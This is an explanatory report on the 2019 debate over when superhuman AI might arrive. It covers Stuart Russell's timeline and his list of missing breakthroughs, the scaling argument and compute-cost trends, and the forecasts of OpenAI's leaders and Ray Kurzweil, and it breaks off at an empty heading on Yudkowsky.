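# When would superhuman AI arrive? The 2019 debate between alarmists and sceptics

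## The terms of the debate and the state of AI in 2019

Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that exceeds people across the abilities that matter for acting in the world. Nobody had built it in 2019, and computer scientists argued in books, newspapers and journals about when somebody would and whether the prospect called for immediate action. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, published *Human Compatible* that October and expected superhuman AI within his children's lifetime. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Yann LeCun of Facebook and the roboticist Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were among those who thought the prospect remote, badly conceived or no cause for alarm.

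### Definitions

Narrow AI performs one kind of task, such as recognising speech or playing Go. AlphaZero, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, shows how wide a range of tasks narrow AI can cover. In *Chapter 3. Stuart J. Russell* of the interview collection *Architects of Intelligence*, Russell told the writer Martin Ford that AlphaZero learned three board games to a superhuman level in under a day, using the same software for each. It works only where two players take turns, see the whole board and know the rules, so it could not play poker, where a player cannot see the other hands, or drive a car.

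Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle any kind of task. Russell's examples were designing a new high-speed boat, laying the table for dinner, and working out what is wrong with a dog, perhaps after reading everything written on canine medicine. He regarded AGI as a recent name for what AI researchers had always wanted to build.

Human-level AI is AI able to do all, or nearly all, the tasks that people can do, and many writers use the phrase as a synonym of AGI. Definitions vary, so two people who give different dates for "AGI" may disagree only about what the term means. Surveys of researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence", and the blog Slate Star Codex compares two versions of it. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and colleagues asked about machines that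 could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched the average accountant, translator and radiographer but could not lay bricks might meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but would not meet Grace's. OpenAI (2019), the San Francisco laboratory, set a still higher standard for AGI in one respect, requiring a system to master fields to the level of a world expert and to master more of them than any one human. Such a system would already be superhuman.

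Machines reach human level on different abilities at different times, and Russell doubted that there would ever be a moment when they were simply comparable to people. He told Ford that once a machine can read at all, it can read every book ever written, while no human reads more than a tiny fraction of them. Computers already multiplied million-digit numbers with ease, but they lagged badly on other abilities. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell pointed out that machines needed thousands or millions of examples to learn what a child learns from one or two. By the time a machine catches up on the last of these abilities, it will be far ahead on many others, so superhuman AI could arrive soon after human-level AI, or at the same time.

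A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level. It is best expressed as a probability for each future year rather than as a date. The sum of the probabilities for all years up to year *t*, written F(*t*), is the forecaster's probability that AI will have reached that level by then. The 50% year is the year in which F(*t*) reaches one half. It need not be the most probable year, and AI could reach the level well before or after it. Someone who thinks human-level AI will probably never arrive has no 50% year for it. In Grace's survey, the combined answers put the 50% year at 2062 and the 10% year at 2026, as Slate Star Codex reports. A newspaper could accurately have reported those answers as either "not for decades" or "possibly within ten years". Two forecasters can also share a 50% year of 2060 and still disagree on practical questions, if one sees a 10% chance before 2030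 and the other sees almost none.

Much of the argument about dates concerned the roles of conceptual breakthroughs and scaling in AI progress. A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that makes possible what more effort with existing methods would not. Scaling means improving a system by giving the same kind of method more computing power, more data and more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Russell, again speaking to Ford, used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In his view, the breakthroughs were the search algorithms that people had designed some thirty years earlier, and the victory, which the press called a breakthrough, demonstrated them on much faster hardware. He told getAbstract in *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization* that he thought AI in 2019 was still several breakthroughs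 short of human level.

### What AI could and could not do

The most impressive results of the year came from video games. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five each see only part of the map and matches last about 45 minutes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) attribute the win mainly to scale. They used existing methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and trained OpenAI Five on thousands of processors for ten months by having it play against itself. But it could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written rules decided the order in which it bought equipment.

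OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days to see whether inventive players could find a weakness in it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though this slightly overstates its strength because the 3,140 games that human players abandoned are counted as wins. Still, only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it.

DeepMind went further with StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources and build armies. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), announced on 30 October, its program ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server, under the ordinary rules and with a cap on how fast it could act. Self-play alone was very unlikely to find good strategies among so many possible moves, so DeepMind first trained the program to imitate human games, which alone made it better than 84% of players. One of the professionals who tried it said he could still spot weaknesses. Neither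 program could do anything outside its game.

Generality seemed nearer in language. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February, is a language model, a neural network (a layered web of simple connected units) that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a system that could write coherent paragraphs and make rudimentary attempts at translation and summary without being trained for either. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on topics common on the web, such as Brexit, but did worse on technical subjects. It also sometimes described fires burning under water. It scored about 71% on a test of pronouns that a reader can resolve only with everyday knowledge, compared with a previous record of 64% and human scores above 92%.

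GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data, which made it relevant to how far scaling would go. Alec Radford (2019) and his co-authors, who built it, still described the AI systems of the day as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists".

Reading tests gave the most confusing evidence. GLUE, a set of nine tasks in English comprehension, appeared in April 2018, when the best systems scored 69 out of 100. Its designers wrote that solving it was beyond current methods. Six months later Google's BERT, a method of training a network on large amounts of text before adapting it to a particular task, scored 80.5. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, against 87.1 for people without special expertise. Yet on a companion set of sentence pairs that tests particular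 features of grammar and logic, systems scored only 0.42 on a scale where people scored 0.80, and on some features the systems did no better than chance.

Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019) describes how two researchers in Taiwan showed that a high score can mislead. They gave BERT a test in which the reader picks the unstated assumption that makes an argument work, and it scored 77, close to an untrained person's 80. The researchers then found cues to the answers in the wording. Choosing the option that contained the word "not", for example, was right 61% of the time. When they removed such cues, BERT's score fell to 53, no better than guessing. Sam Bowman, the New York University linguist behind GLUE, thought the model had learned something substantial about language but was a long way from understanding it robustly. His group had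 already released a harder test, SuperGLUE, on which no system had matched people by October 2019.

Progress on self-driving cars was slower. Russell told Ford that in some Californian trials the humans on board still felt they had to intervene as often as once a mile, and that we would be lucky to have the problem solved within five years.

Investors were less cautious, and on 22 July Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI. The two companies were to build a computing platform that, in OpenAI's words, "will scale to AGI", and Microsoft (2019) likewise spoke of delivering on the promise of artificial general intelligence. The investment is poor evidence about when AGI would arrive, because Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technologies it developed along the way, so it could profit before then. But the deal did make AGI a stated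 commercial aim of one of the largest companies in the world.

### The exchange of 2019

In February the literary agent John Brockman published *Possible Minds*, in which twenty-five contributors discussed the warnings about learning machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had published in 1950. Several put AGI two to four decades away. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued against the fear of an AI takeover in an article published on 26 September. The ethicist David Leslie reviewed *Human Compatible* in *Nature* on 2 October, six days before the book came out, and was unconvinced. Mitchell's book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, appeared the same month. She answered Russell in the *New York Times* on 31 October, one day after DeepMind announced AlphaStar's ranking.

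### "Alarmists" and "sceptics"

The word "alarmist" had been part of the debate for several years by 2019. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Cade Metz, 2018) describes a dinner in November 2014 at which Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and his researchers tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. Zuckerberg thought Musk was behaving like an alarmist.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century, for the worst anti-technology idea. ITIF (2015) listed alarmists who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse" first among the nominees, ahead of campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and states that restricted automatic number-plate readers. The alarmists won the public vote with 27%.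 In announcing the result, ITIF (2016) named Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking and argued that panic would discourage investment in research. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded in the same statement that neither man was personally a Luddite and that hardly anyone had put more money into AI than Musk.

The comparison was also historically shaky. The original Luddites were skilled users of textile technology, as Fortune (2023) points out, and they opposed industrialists who used machines to take away their living. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* objected at the time that not all innovation is good, so opposing some of it is no disgrace.

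Some alarmists were insiders, although the word suggests outsiders who dislike the technology. Many people who worked on AI had trained with Russell's textbook, and Musk had helped to found OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, encouraged the image of alarmists as outsiders when he said that Musk's allies were philosophers, social scientists and writers rather than people who worked on AI.

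"Sceptic" misleads in a different way, because it suggests someone who doubts that superhuman AI is possible. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, the organisers asked nine panellists whether it was. Eight said yes, and Musk said no as a joke, according to Metz. LeCun, widely regarded as a sceptic, had helped to develop one of the main kinds of neural network. The people called sceptics doubted the predicted date, the coherence of the idea or the danger, and a person could easily doubt one of these and accept the others. This report uses "alarmist" and "sceptic" only because the participants used them or because no better words exist.

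### When, and how dangerous

The labels also conflate when superhuman AI will arrive with how dangerous it will be. As Slate Star Codex points out, someone can believe that AI will come very soon and be perfectly safe, or that it is a long way off but we must start preparing now. Earlier research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI early and rating the risk high.

| | Date uncertain, could come early | Decades away or further |
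|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to prepare for now | Stuart Russell | Demis Hassabis, Bill Gates |
| No cause for alarm now | – | Melanie Mitchell, Oren Etzioni |

The placements in the table are approximate. Russell also guessed that superhuman AI was decades away, but he insisted that nobody could rule out an earlier date. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Metz that the threat had not arrived and that researchers should use the quiet period to prepare for "the decades to come". He considered both Musk and Zuckerberg extreme. Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also thought superintelligence seemed decades off, but wanted people to consider the consequences anyway. Mitchell did not think superintelligence was near. Musk is hard to place in either column because the warnings Metz quotes from him are undated. The empty cell represents a coherent position, though Slate Star Codex names nobody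 who holds it.

Hassabis and Etzioni both thought that superhuman AI was some way off. Hassabis saw this as time to prepare, but Etzioni thought it made no sense to spend so much time worrying when the systems of the day were so limited.

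## Stuart Russell's view: within his children's lifetime, at a date no one can predict

Russell expected superhuman AI within his children's lifetime, but he gave the estimate reluctantly and did not put much trust in it. He offered it at a meeting of the World Economic Forum, when somebody asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. He reminded his listeners of the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear at a meeting but not say who said it, and added that his remark was strictly off the record. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article that named him, with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots. Kanta Dihal (2020) quotes the story from *Human Compatible* in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*. By the time Danny Fortson interviewed him for The Times of London, Russell would talk only to journalists who first agreed to leave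 out the Terminator.

### His estimate in years

In *Human Compatible*, Russell put his timeline at "say eighty years", or about 2099 counting from 2019, and called it considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this figure, the most exact in the book, in his review *Russell's Human Compatible* on the blog Overcoming Bias. Russell gave similar estimates elsewhere. Fortson took "in my kid's lifetime" to mean the next 70 or 80 years, and reported that Russell admitted he was probably wrong. In a podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (2020), Russell expected human-level AI towards the end of the century and said most researchers expected it around the middle. He had told Ford in 2018 that "my children's lifetime" was partly a hedge, since medicine might make their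 lives a good deal longer.

The comparison with other researchers seems fair, since the 50% year in Grace's survey was 2062, some 37 years before Russell's date. But Russell did not say what probability he attached to his eighty years. If he meant that superhuman AI would almost certainly exist by then, his own 50% year might have been no later than anyone else's. His remarks to Carroll sound more like a central guess. If they were, Russell expected superhuman AI later than most of his colleagues did, even though critics counted him among the alarmists.

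"Within my children's lifetime" is a longer time than "within a generation or two", though the two are easy to confuse. A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, so a generation or two from 2019 means between 2044 and 2079. Russell's eighty years end two decades after 2079 and span roughly three generations. "A generation or two" better describes the mid-century date that he attributed to most researchers.

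Russell was firmer about the near future, writing in *Human Compatible* that AI was "quite unlikely" to succeed in the next few years. He did not claim that eventual success was certain.

### The missing breakthroughs

Russell told Carroll that about half a dozen major breakthroughs lay between existing AI and human level. He thought many of the other components already existed. Logicians had worked out how to represent knowledge and reason with it before there were computers, and his group at Berkeley had a language called BLOG for combining such knowledge with uncertain evidence. He described to Ford how a system of this kind monitors compliance with the nuclear test-ban treaty. People write down what they know about how seismic signals travel through the earth and how noisy the detectors are, and the program combines this with the raw signals from stations around the world. It then works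 out what happened that day, where and how deep it was, and whether it might have been a nuclear explosion.

In that system, people had to put the geophysics into a formal language themselves. The first ability Russell thought was missing was turning ordinary language into knowledge, which would let a machine learn the geophysics from a textbook. He proposed to Ford a test in which a machine would read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, not multiple-choice questions, and show the derivations that led to its answers. If it did this in a principled way, it should be able to go on to physics and biology.

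Russell did not regard high marks alone as proof of understanding. The Japanese researcher Noriko Arai had trained a system on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, and it found its answers through statistical correlations between the words in the question and those in the answer. According to Russell, Arai freely admitted that it understood none of the questions. Even so, Russell told Alex Woodson (2020) of the Carnegie Council that researchers would probably figure out language in the 2020s, if imperfectly. He expected at least one item to come off his list long before the end of the century.

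People also build new concepts on top of old ones. A student who knows what an atom is can learn what a molecule is, and then what a chemical reaction is. Russell told Woodson that this accumulation of concepts was one of the major open problems. A child who learns what a giraffe is can connect it with what she already knows about animals, necks and trees. A network trained on millions of animal photographs can name the animals, but Russell told Carroll that it cannot determine which of them could pick up a suitcase.

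He explained the problem of planning over long periods in most detail. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could look perhaps 50 moves ahead. He told Carroll that if each move were a command from the brain to a muscle, 50 moves would cover about a tenth of a second, while a PhD takes something like a trillion. People can plan that far ahead because they plan in layers. Someone who has to be in Paris decides to fly there tomorrow, then works out when to pack and how to reach the airport. She doesn't plan the movements of her fingers until she is closing the suitcase.

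A simplified calculation shows how much planning in layers reduces the work. Suppose the journey takes a billion muscle commands, with two options for each. A planner that compared every possible sequence would have to consider 2^1,000,000,000 of them, a number with about 300 million digits. Now suppose the planner divides the journey into ten stages, each stage into ten smaller ones, and so on through nine layers, with two options for every stage. For each set of ten stages, it compares 2^10, or 1,024, sequences. It plans nine such sets to reach the first muscle command, comparing 9,216 sequences in total. In real journeys the details of one stage often affect another, but planning in layers still cuts the number of comparisons enormously.

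Computers could already plan in this way when people supplied the layers. Russell said manufacturers had used such algorithms to plan a month of factory work, down to some 600 million separate operations. Nobody knew how a machine could invent the higher-level actions. People inherit most of these actions from their culture. For example, nobody could plan to do a PhD before the degree existed.

The last item is managing the machine's own thinking. In many situations, computing the best possible action would take longer than the universe will last, so a machine has to choose what to think about and when to stop. AlphaGo did this to some extent. Russell told Ford that it learned to control its deliberations and so found good moves with less computation. But AlphaGo only had to decide which lines of play to examine more closely. A robot on its way to the airport would have to decide whether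 to spend the next second thinking about the traffic, the departure time or where the passport is. Sometimes it should act without deliberating, as a person does when blinking at an approaching finger.

Russell told Carroll that researchers could make all of the half-dozen breakthroughs on the list and still find that the system did not work because of something nobody had thought of, though he believed they would be close by then.

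### Why he expected the breakthroughs to come

Russell saw no obstacle in principle to superhuman AI. A report by AI100, a long-running study of the field, had claimed that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell asked in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article he adapted from the book, what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. This is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, but it doesn't help predict when superhuman AI would arrive.

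Russell based his estimate of the date on the state of the field. He told Ford that researchers understood the missing breakthroughs well enough to describe them and had inklings of the solutions, so "we're just waiting for a bit of inspiration". He added that probably more clever people were working on them than ever before, largely because of companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu. *Human Compatible* puts investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, with more in the previous five years than in all the field's earlier history. Russell's own AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990 and over nine hundred when he wrote the book.

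Some of the history Russell tells counts against these reasons. The organisers of the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, where AI officially began, could also describe their problems. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. Russell remarks that the field was still working on all of these problems.

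The link between money and ideas is also unclear. Russell told Ford that the celebrated results in speech and vision demonstrated breakthroughs from the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to the book, the work that led to deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) took place in the lean years after a commercial boom in AI had collapsed, when he was teaching those 25 students. The well-funded years therefore mostly produced engineering that applied important ideas from years when money was scarce. Russell's examples do not show that a larger field has more good ideas than a small one, though it may.

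He insisted that engineering would not be enough. He told Ford that breakthroughs of this kind "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". This is unlikely to have been a careless remark, since the introduction to *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) explains that interviewees could revise their words before publication. He believed that the hardware was already good enough, and told Carroll that some computers exceeded the theoretical maximum throughput of the human brain. More data would not help with a task like building a factory, because there are no records of billions of factories for a network to learn from, and he thought imitation would be a senseless way to build one anyway.

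This is also why he thought the date was unpredictable. Forecasters can extrapolate the growth of computing power, but not the arrival of new ideas. When people asked him for a date, he often told the story of Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction the morning after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power. OpenAI was already working on the opposite assumption with its Dota 2 program and GPT-2.

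### Sudden, but probably not soon

In the passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, Russell wrote that if AI needed just one more conceptual breakthrough, superintelligence "could arrive quite suddenly" and people would probably be unprepared. But he was fairly confident of "some breathing space", because several major breakthroughs were missing. In *Will AI rule the world?*, Harry de Quetteville's later interview with him for the *Daily Telegraph*, Russell counted at least half a dozen significant steps still to take, yet said superintelligence could arrive "overnight" and that he knew serious researchers who expected it within five years.

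Russell thought a new idea could arrive suddenly, but he did not expect the world to change in a day. He told Fortson that there would be no "big bang", only a steady series of advances. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* notes that his case for concern does not assume an extremely fast takeoff, meaning a leap from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in a very short time.

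Hanson was not persuaded. He thought Russell made his request sound modest by saying that there was plenty of time and that a few bright people should look into the problem. In Hanson's view, Russell was really asking the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, a task so large that work on it had to start eighty years early. Hanson also noticed that Russell suggested elsewhere in the book that there might be much less time. Russell wrote that no time would be left if machines began to improve themselves rapidly before anyone had worked out how to control them.

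Hanson mainly objected that nobody knew even roughly how such distant systems would work or how people would organise them. He compared Russell's warning to a warning in 1500 about nuclear weapons, and rejected Russell's comparison with an asteroid due in 2069. He thought people would learn slowly and would know a lot more a decade before such systems arrived.

A rough model shows that Russell's two views are compatible. He told Ford that the missing breakthroughs were comparable in magnitude to a dozen that AI had produced over the previous sixty years, an average of one every five years. Suppose breakthroughs keep arriving at random at that average rate, and each is one of those still missing. The chance of having them all by a given date then depends heavily on how many are missing.

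| Breakthroughs missing | Average wait | Chance of having them all within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 10 years | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 15 years | 8% | 32% |
| 6 | 30 years | under 0.1% | 2% |

In this model, every breakthrough is equally unpredictable and any of them could come tomorrow, but it is very unlikely that all six missing ones will come within ten years. Russell could therefore say without contradiction that nobody could predict the date and that it was probably not close.

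Russell's stated reasons support an earlier date than his estimate of eighty years, unless he was allowing several decades for obstacles nobody had yet noticed. At the historical rate, six breakthroughs take thirty years on average, which gives 2049, close to the mid-century date he attributed to other researchers. He also believed the rate had probably risen.

The model also poses a problem for Hanson. When two breakthroughs are missing, the average wait is a decade, but there is a 59% chance that it will be shorter. To have that notice, people would also need to know that only two were left, which is doubtful because Russell admits that the list might be incomplete.

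The weakest assumption is that each breakthrough removes only one item from the list. Russell says that deep learning, from about 2011, brought dramatic advances in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation, which he calls three of the most important open problems in the field. If a single idea did as much for language, concepts and planning, a list of six could shrink to three, and the chance of finishing it within ten years would rise from 2% to 32%.

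## The view that human-level AI could come much sooner

Some researchers thought that more computing power might largely make up for the breakthroughs Russell said were missing. If so, human-level AI could arrive within a decade or two, though hardly any of them predicted that it would. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, but OpenAI's leaders said only that nobody could rule out an early date.

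They also disagreed about whether to welcome human-level AI. Kurzweil was enthusiastic and expected people to merge with their machines. OpenAI's leaders hoped for enormous benefits but worried about safety. Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, were alarmed. Yudkowsky thought people were waiting for a warning that would never come.

### The scaling argument

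In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argued that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation had outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. In his view, the computing power available to a researcher barely changes during a single project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know. This helps at first, but the gains level off and the program becomes too complicated to benefit from faster machines. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler program that uses far more of it outperforms the complicated one.

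His examples run from the 1970s to the 2010s. In a government-sponsored speech recognition competition, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more calculation. Chess researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching deeply through possible moves. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning by playing themselves.

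Russell had credited Deep Blue's victory to its search algorithms, whereas Sutton credited its computing power. Deep Blue needed both, so its victory doesn't settle whether algorithms or computing power would limit future AI. A forecast depends on whether the learning methods of 2019, like chess search in the 1960s, were already good enough and lacked only the hardware.

Sutton did not claim that they were, and he gave no date for human-level AI. He wanted researchers to build methods that could discover the world's complexity on their own, and somebody might still have to invent those methods. Even the networks that had outperformed earlier methods in computer vision used a human idea, convolution, which makes a network look for the same patterns in every part of a picture.

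The next step in the argument is how fast computation was growing. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much arithmetic went into training fifteen well-known systems, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. Where the researchers knew a network's design, they counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. The two methods agreed closely for AlexNet, but the researchers claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three.

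They found that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Doubling every two years, roughly the rate from 1959 to 2012, would have given only a sevenfold increase. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers learning to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

At one doubling every 3.4 months, computation doubles about 17.6 times in five years. If the trend had continued from May 2018, the largest training run of May 2023 would have used about 2^17.6, or 200,000, times as much computation as the largest of May 2018. Someone who judged the prospects of AI by the systems of 2018 would then have been looking at machines trained with a tiny fraction of the computation available five years later.

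But computation is only an input to AI research, and OpenAI acknowledged that using a huge amount of it sometimes just reveals the weaknesses of existing algorithms. It also listed important results that had needed very little. One was the Transformer, the network design on which OpenAI later built GPT-2. Its inventors trained it with 0.089 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. AlphaGo Zero used roughly twenty thousand times as much. GPT-2 was the best evidence for scaling, but its design came from a new idea that had needed little computation, which fits Russell's view of how AI advances.

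The last step is that one method can produce many abilities. In testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 26 June 2018 (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*), OpenAI's co-founder said that programmers used to write a separate system for each problem, whereas the recent advances in images, speech, translation and games all came from neural networks of a kind devised in the 1980s. Those networks had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has real ones, though he warned that the numbers were not directly comparable.

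In Brockman's examples, engineers still had to train a new network for each task. GPT-2 was stronger evidence because a single network produced both its rudimentary translations and its summaries. If one network could acquire several abilities like this, researchers might not need a separate idea for every item on Russell's list. But inventing plans that nobody had thought of was still far beyond clumsy translation, and GPT-2 had shown no such ability.

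Nobody knew how much computation human-level AI would need. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a milestone that the researcher Ryan Carey proposed: enough computation to run a human brain for 18 years. An AI system trained with that much might match an 18-year-old if its algorithms worked as well as the brain's. Russell thought that the algorithms were what was missing.

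### The cost of more computation

Critics in 2019 objected to the scaling argument on the reasonable ground that nobody could pay for such growth for long. OpenAI had conceded that cost would eventually limit the growth. In 2018 the hardware for the largest training runs cost between one and ten million dollars. The table below starts from $5 million and assumes that each run takes the same time and the price of computation halves every two years.

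| Computation doubles every | Growth over five years | Cost of the hardware after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6-fold | $5 million |
| 12 months | 32-fold | $28 million |
| 6 months | 1,000-fold | $900 million |
| 3.4 months | 200,000-fold | $180 billion |

At the rate OpenAI had measured, the hardware for one training run would have cost $180 billion by 2023. Ten months later it would have passed a trillion dollars, OpenAI's estimate of the world's annual hardware spending. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined what would follow if it continued. According to *On AI and Compute*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel played down the trend's importance largely because it would soon have to stop. The post argues in response that the trend might take AI past the brain's computing power before it stopped.

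The objection is decisive against the last row of the table, but much weaker against the others. A laboratory with a billion dollars could have afforded to double its computation every six months for five years, and OpenAI was raising money on that scale. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said most of Microsoft's $1 billion would go on computing power (SiliconANGLE, 2019). That March, OpenAI had also created a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019).

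Researchers were also learning to get the same results with less computation. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, a year after AlphaGo Zero, needed an eighth of the computation to reach the same level. The Transformer matched a translation network from three years earlier with 61 times less computation. These savings made scaling easier, but they came from better algorithms, so they also support the view that ideas mattered most.

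The critics were right about the rate of growth. GPT-3, which used more computation than any other model in 2020, needed only about one and a half times as much as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas the old trend implied several hundred times as much. Growth then resumed more slowly, and investors were willing to pay far more than a sceptic in 2019 might have guessed. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending for the year at about $725 billion. That money also pays for buildings and for computers that serve customers, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of one training run. But the total is not far below the trillion dollars that OpenAI had mentioned in 2018 as a distant limit.

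### What OpenAI's leaders said about dates

OpenAI's leaders avoided naming a year. Brockman told Congress that AGI "may happen sooner than is commonly believed" and that computation could grow substantially every year for at least five years. He did not know whether that growth would be enough or whether AI would need another breakthrough, and he thought it unwise to be very confident either way. He told GameDaily that people had talked about AGI all his life and it hadn't happened, but that nobody could rule it out any more because of advances in hardware.

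Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, went a little further at a conference in November 2018. After reviewing six years of progress, he concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility", according to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018). He pointed out that deep learning had repeatedly overcome barriers that people had thought insurmountable. Between 2011 and 2016, for example, the error rate on a standard image recognition test fell from 26% to 3.1%. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed. He regarded deep learning as one tool among many, and thought it unlikely to produce AGI on its own.

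Sutskever's claim was less radical than it sounded. The researchers in Grace's survey gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2026, and a 10% chance of such a large event happening within eight years is surely a serious possibility. Sutskever may have meant a much higher probability, but he didn't give one.

OpenAI's staff were bolder in private. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reports that they voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half bet it would probably come within 15 years. That is by about 2035, some 27 years before the year by which Grace's survey put the chance of human-level AI at 50%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Brockman defined AGI for Congress as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Grace had asked about every task. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely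 to join a laboratory founded to build it. So the vote shows what well-informed insiders believed, but it is poor evidence that the rest of the field was wrong.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and Musk's warnings

Kurzweil had been predicting human-level AI for three decades. He told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that he first gave a range of about ten years either side of 2029, in a 1989 book, and settled on 2029 in 1999. Stanford held a conference about the prediction, where most of the experts thought human-level AI would take hundreds of years and about a quarter said it would never happen. By 2018, Kurzweil said, the consensus had come down to 20 or 30 years. That put the consensus closer to his own prediction than Grace's survey had, which gave a 50% chance of human-level AI only after more than 40 years.

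He had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, for charity, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge talks with a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. Their rules allowed several hours of conversation, because simple tricks can fool people for a few minutes.

Kurzweil based his forecast on exponential growth. He told Ford that computing power in general doubled every year, and that the computation available for deep learning had recently been doubling every three months. He thought software improved exponentially too, and cited a study by President Obama's scientific advisers of a dozen engineering problems, in which hardware had improved about a thousandfold over ten years and software even more.

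Kurzweil's favourite comparison was with the human genome project, which had collected 1% of the genome after seven years. Critics concluded it would take 700 years. Kurzweil saw that the amount was doubling every year, so the project was only seven doublings from the end, and it finished seven years later. He believed that experts who expected AI to take a century were making the same mistake as those critics. He thought these experts also suffered from "engineer's pessimism", in which someone stuck on a hard problem assumes the whole field will move at his own pace.

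Under exponential growth, even a large error in the starting point shifts a forecast by relatively few years. Suppose AI in 2018 had one millionth of what it needed, instead of 1%. At one doubling a year, human level would be 20 years away instead of seven, so a ten-thousandfold error would delay it by only 13 years. But this holds only if what is missing is a quantity. The genome project met that condition because the genome had a known length and the same method worked for every part of it. Nobody knew what fraction of human-level AI existed in 2018, and any new ideas it still required were not a quantity that doubles every year.

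Kurzweil admitted that computers still could not do some things, such as reliably chain several inferences together. An example is seeing a boy with muddy shoes and inferring that he has probably walked through mud and that his mother will be cross about the kitchen floor. Like Russell, Kurzweil thought researchers had good ideas about how to solve such problems, but he was much more confident than Russell that they would solve them in time.

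Musk did not offer a comparable argument about dates. Ford quotes his remarks that AI research was "summoning the demon" and that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Both concern how bad the outcome could be, and someone who didn't expect superhuman AI until 2100 could agree with them.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

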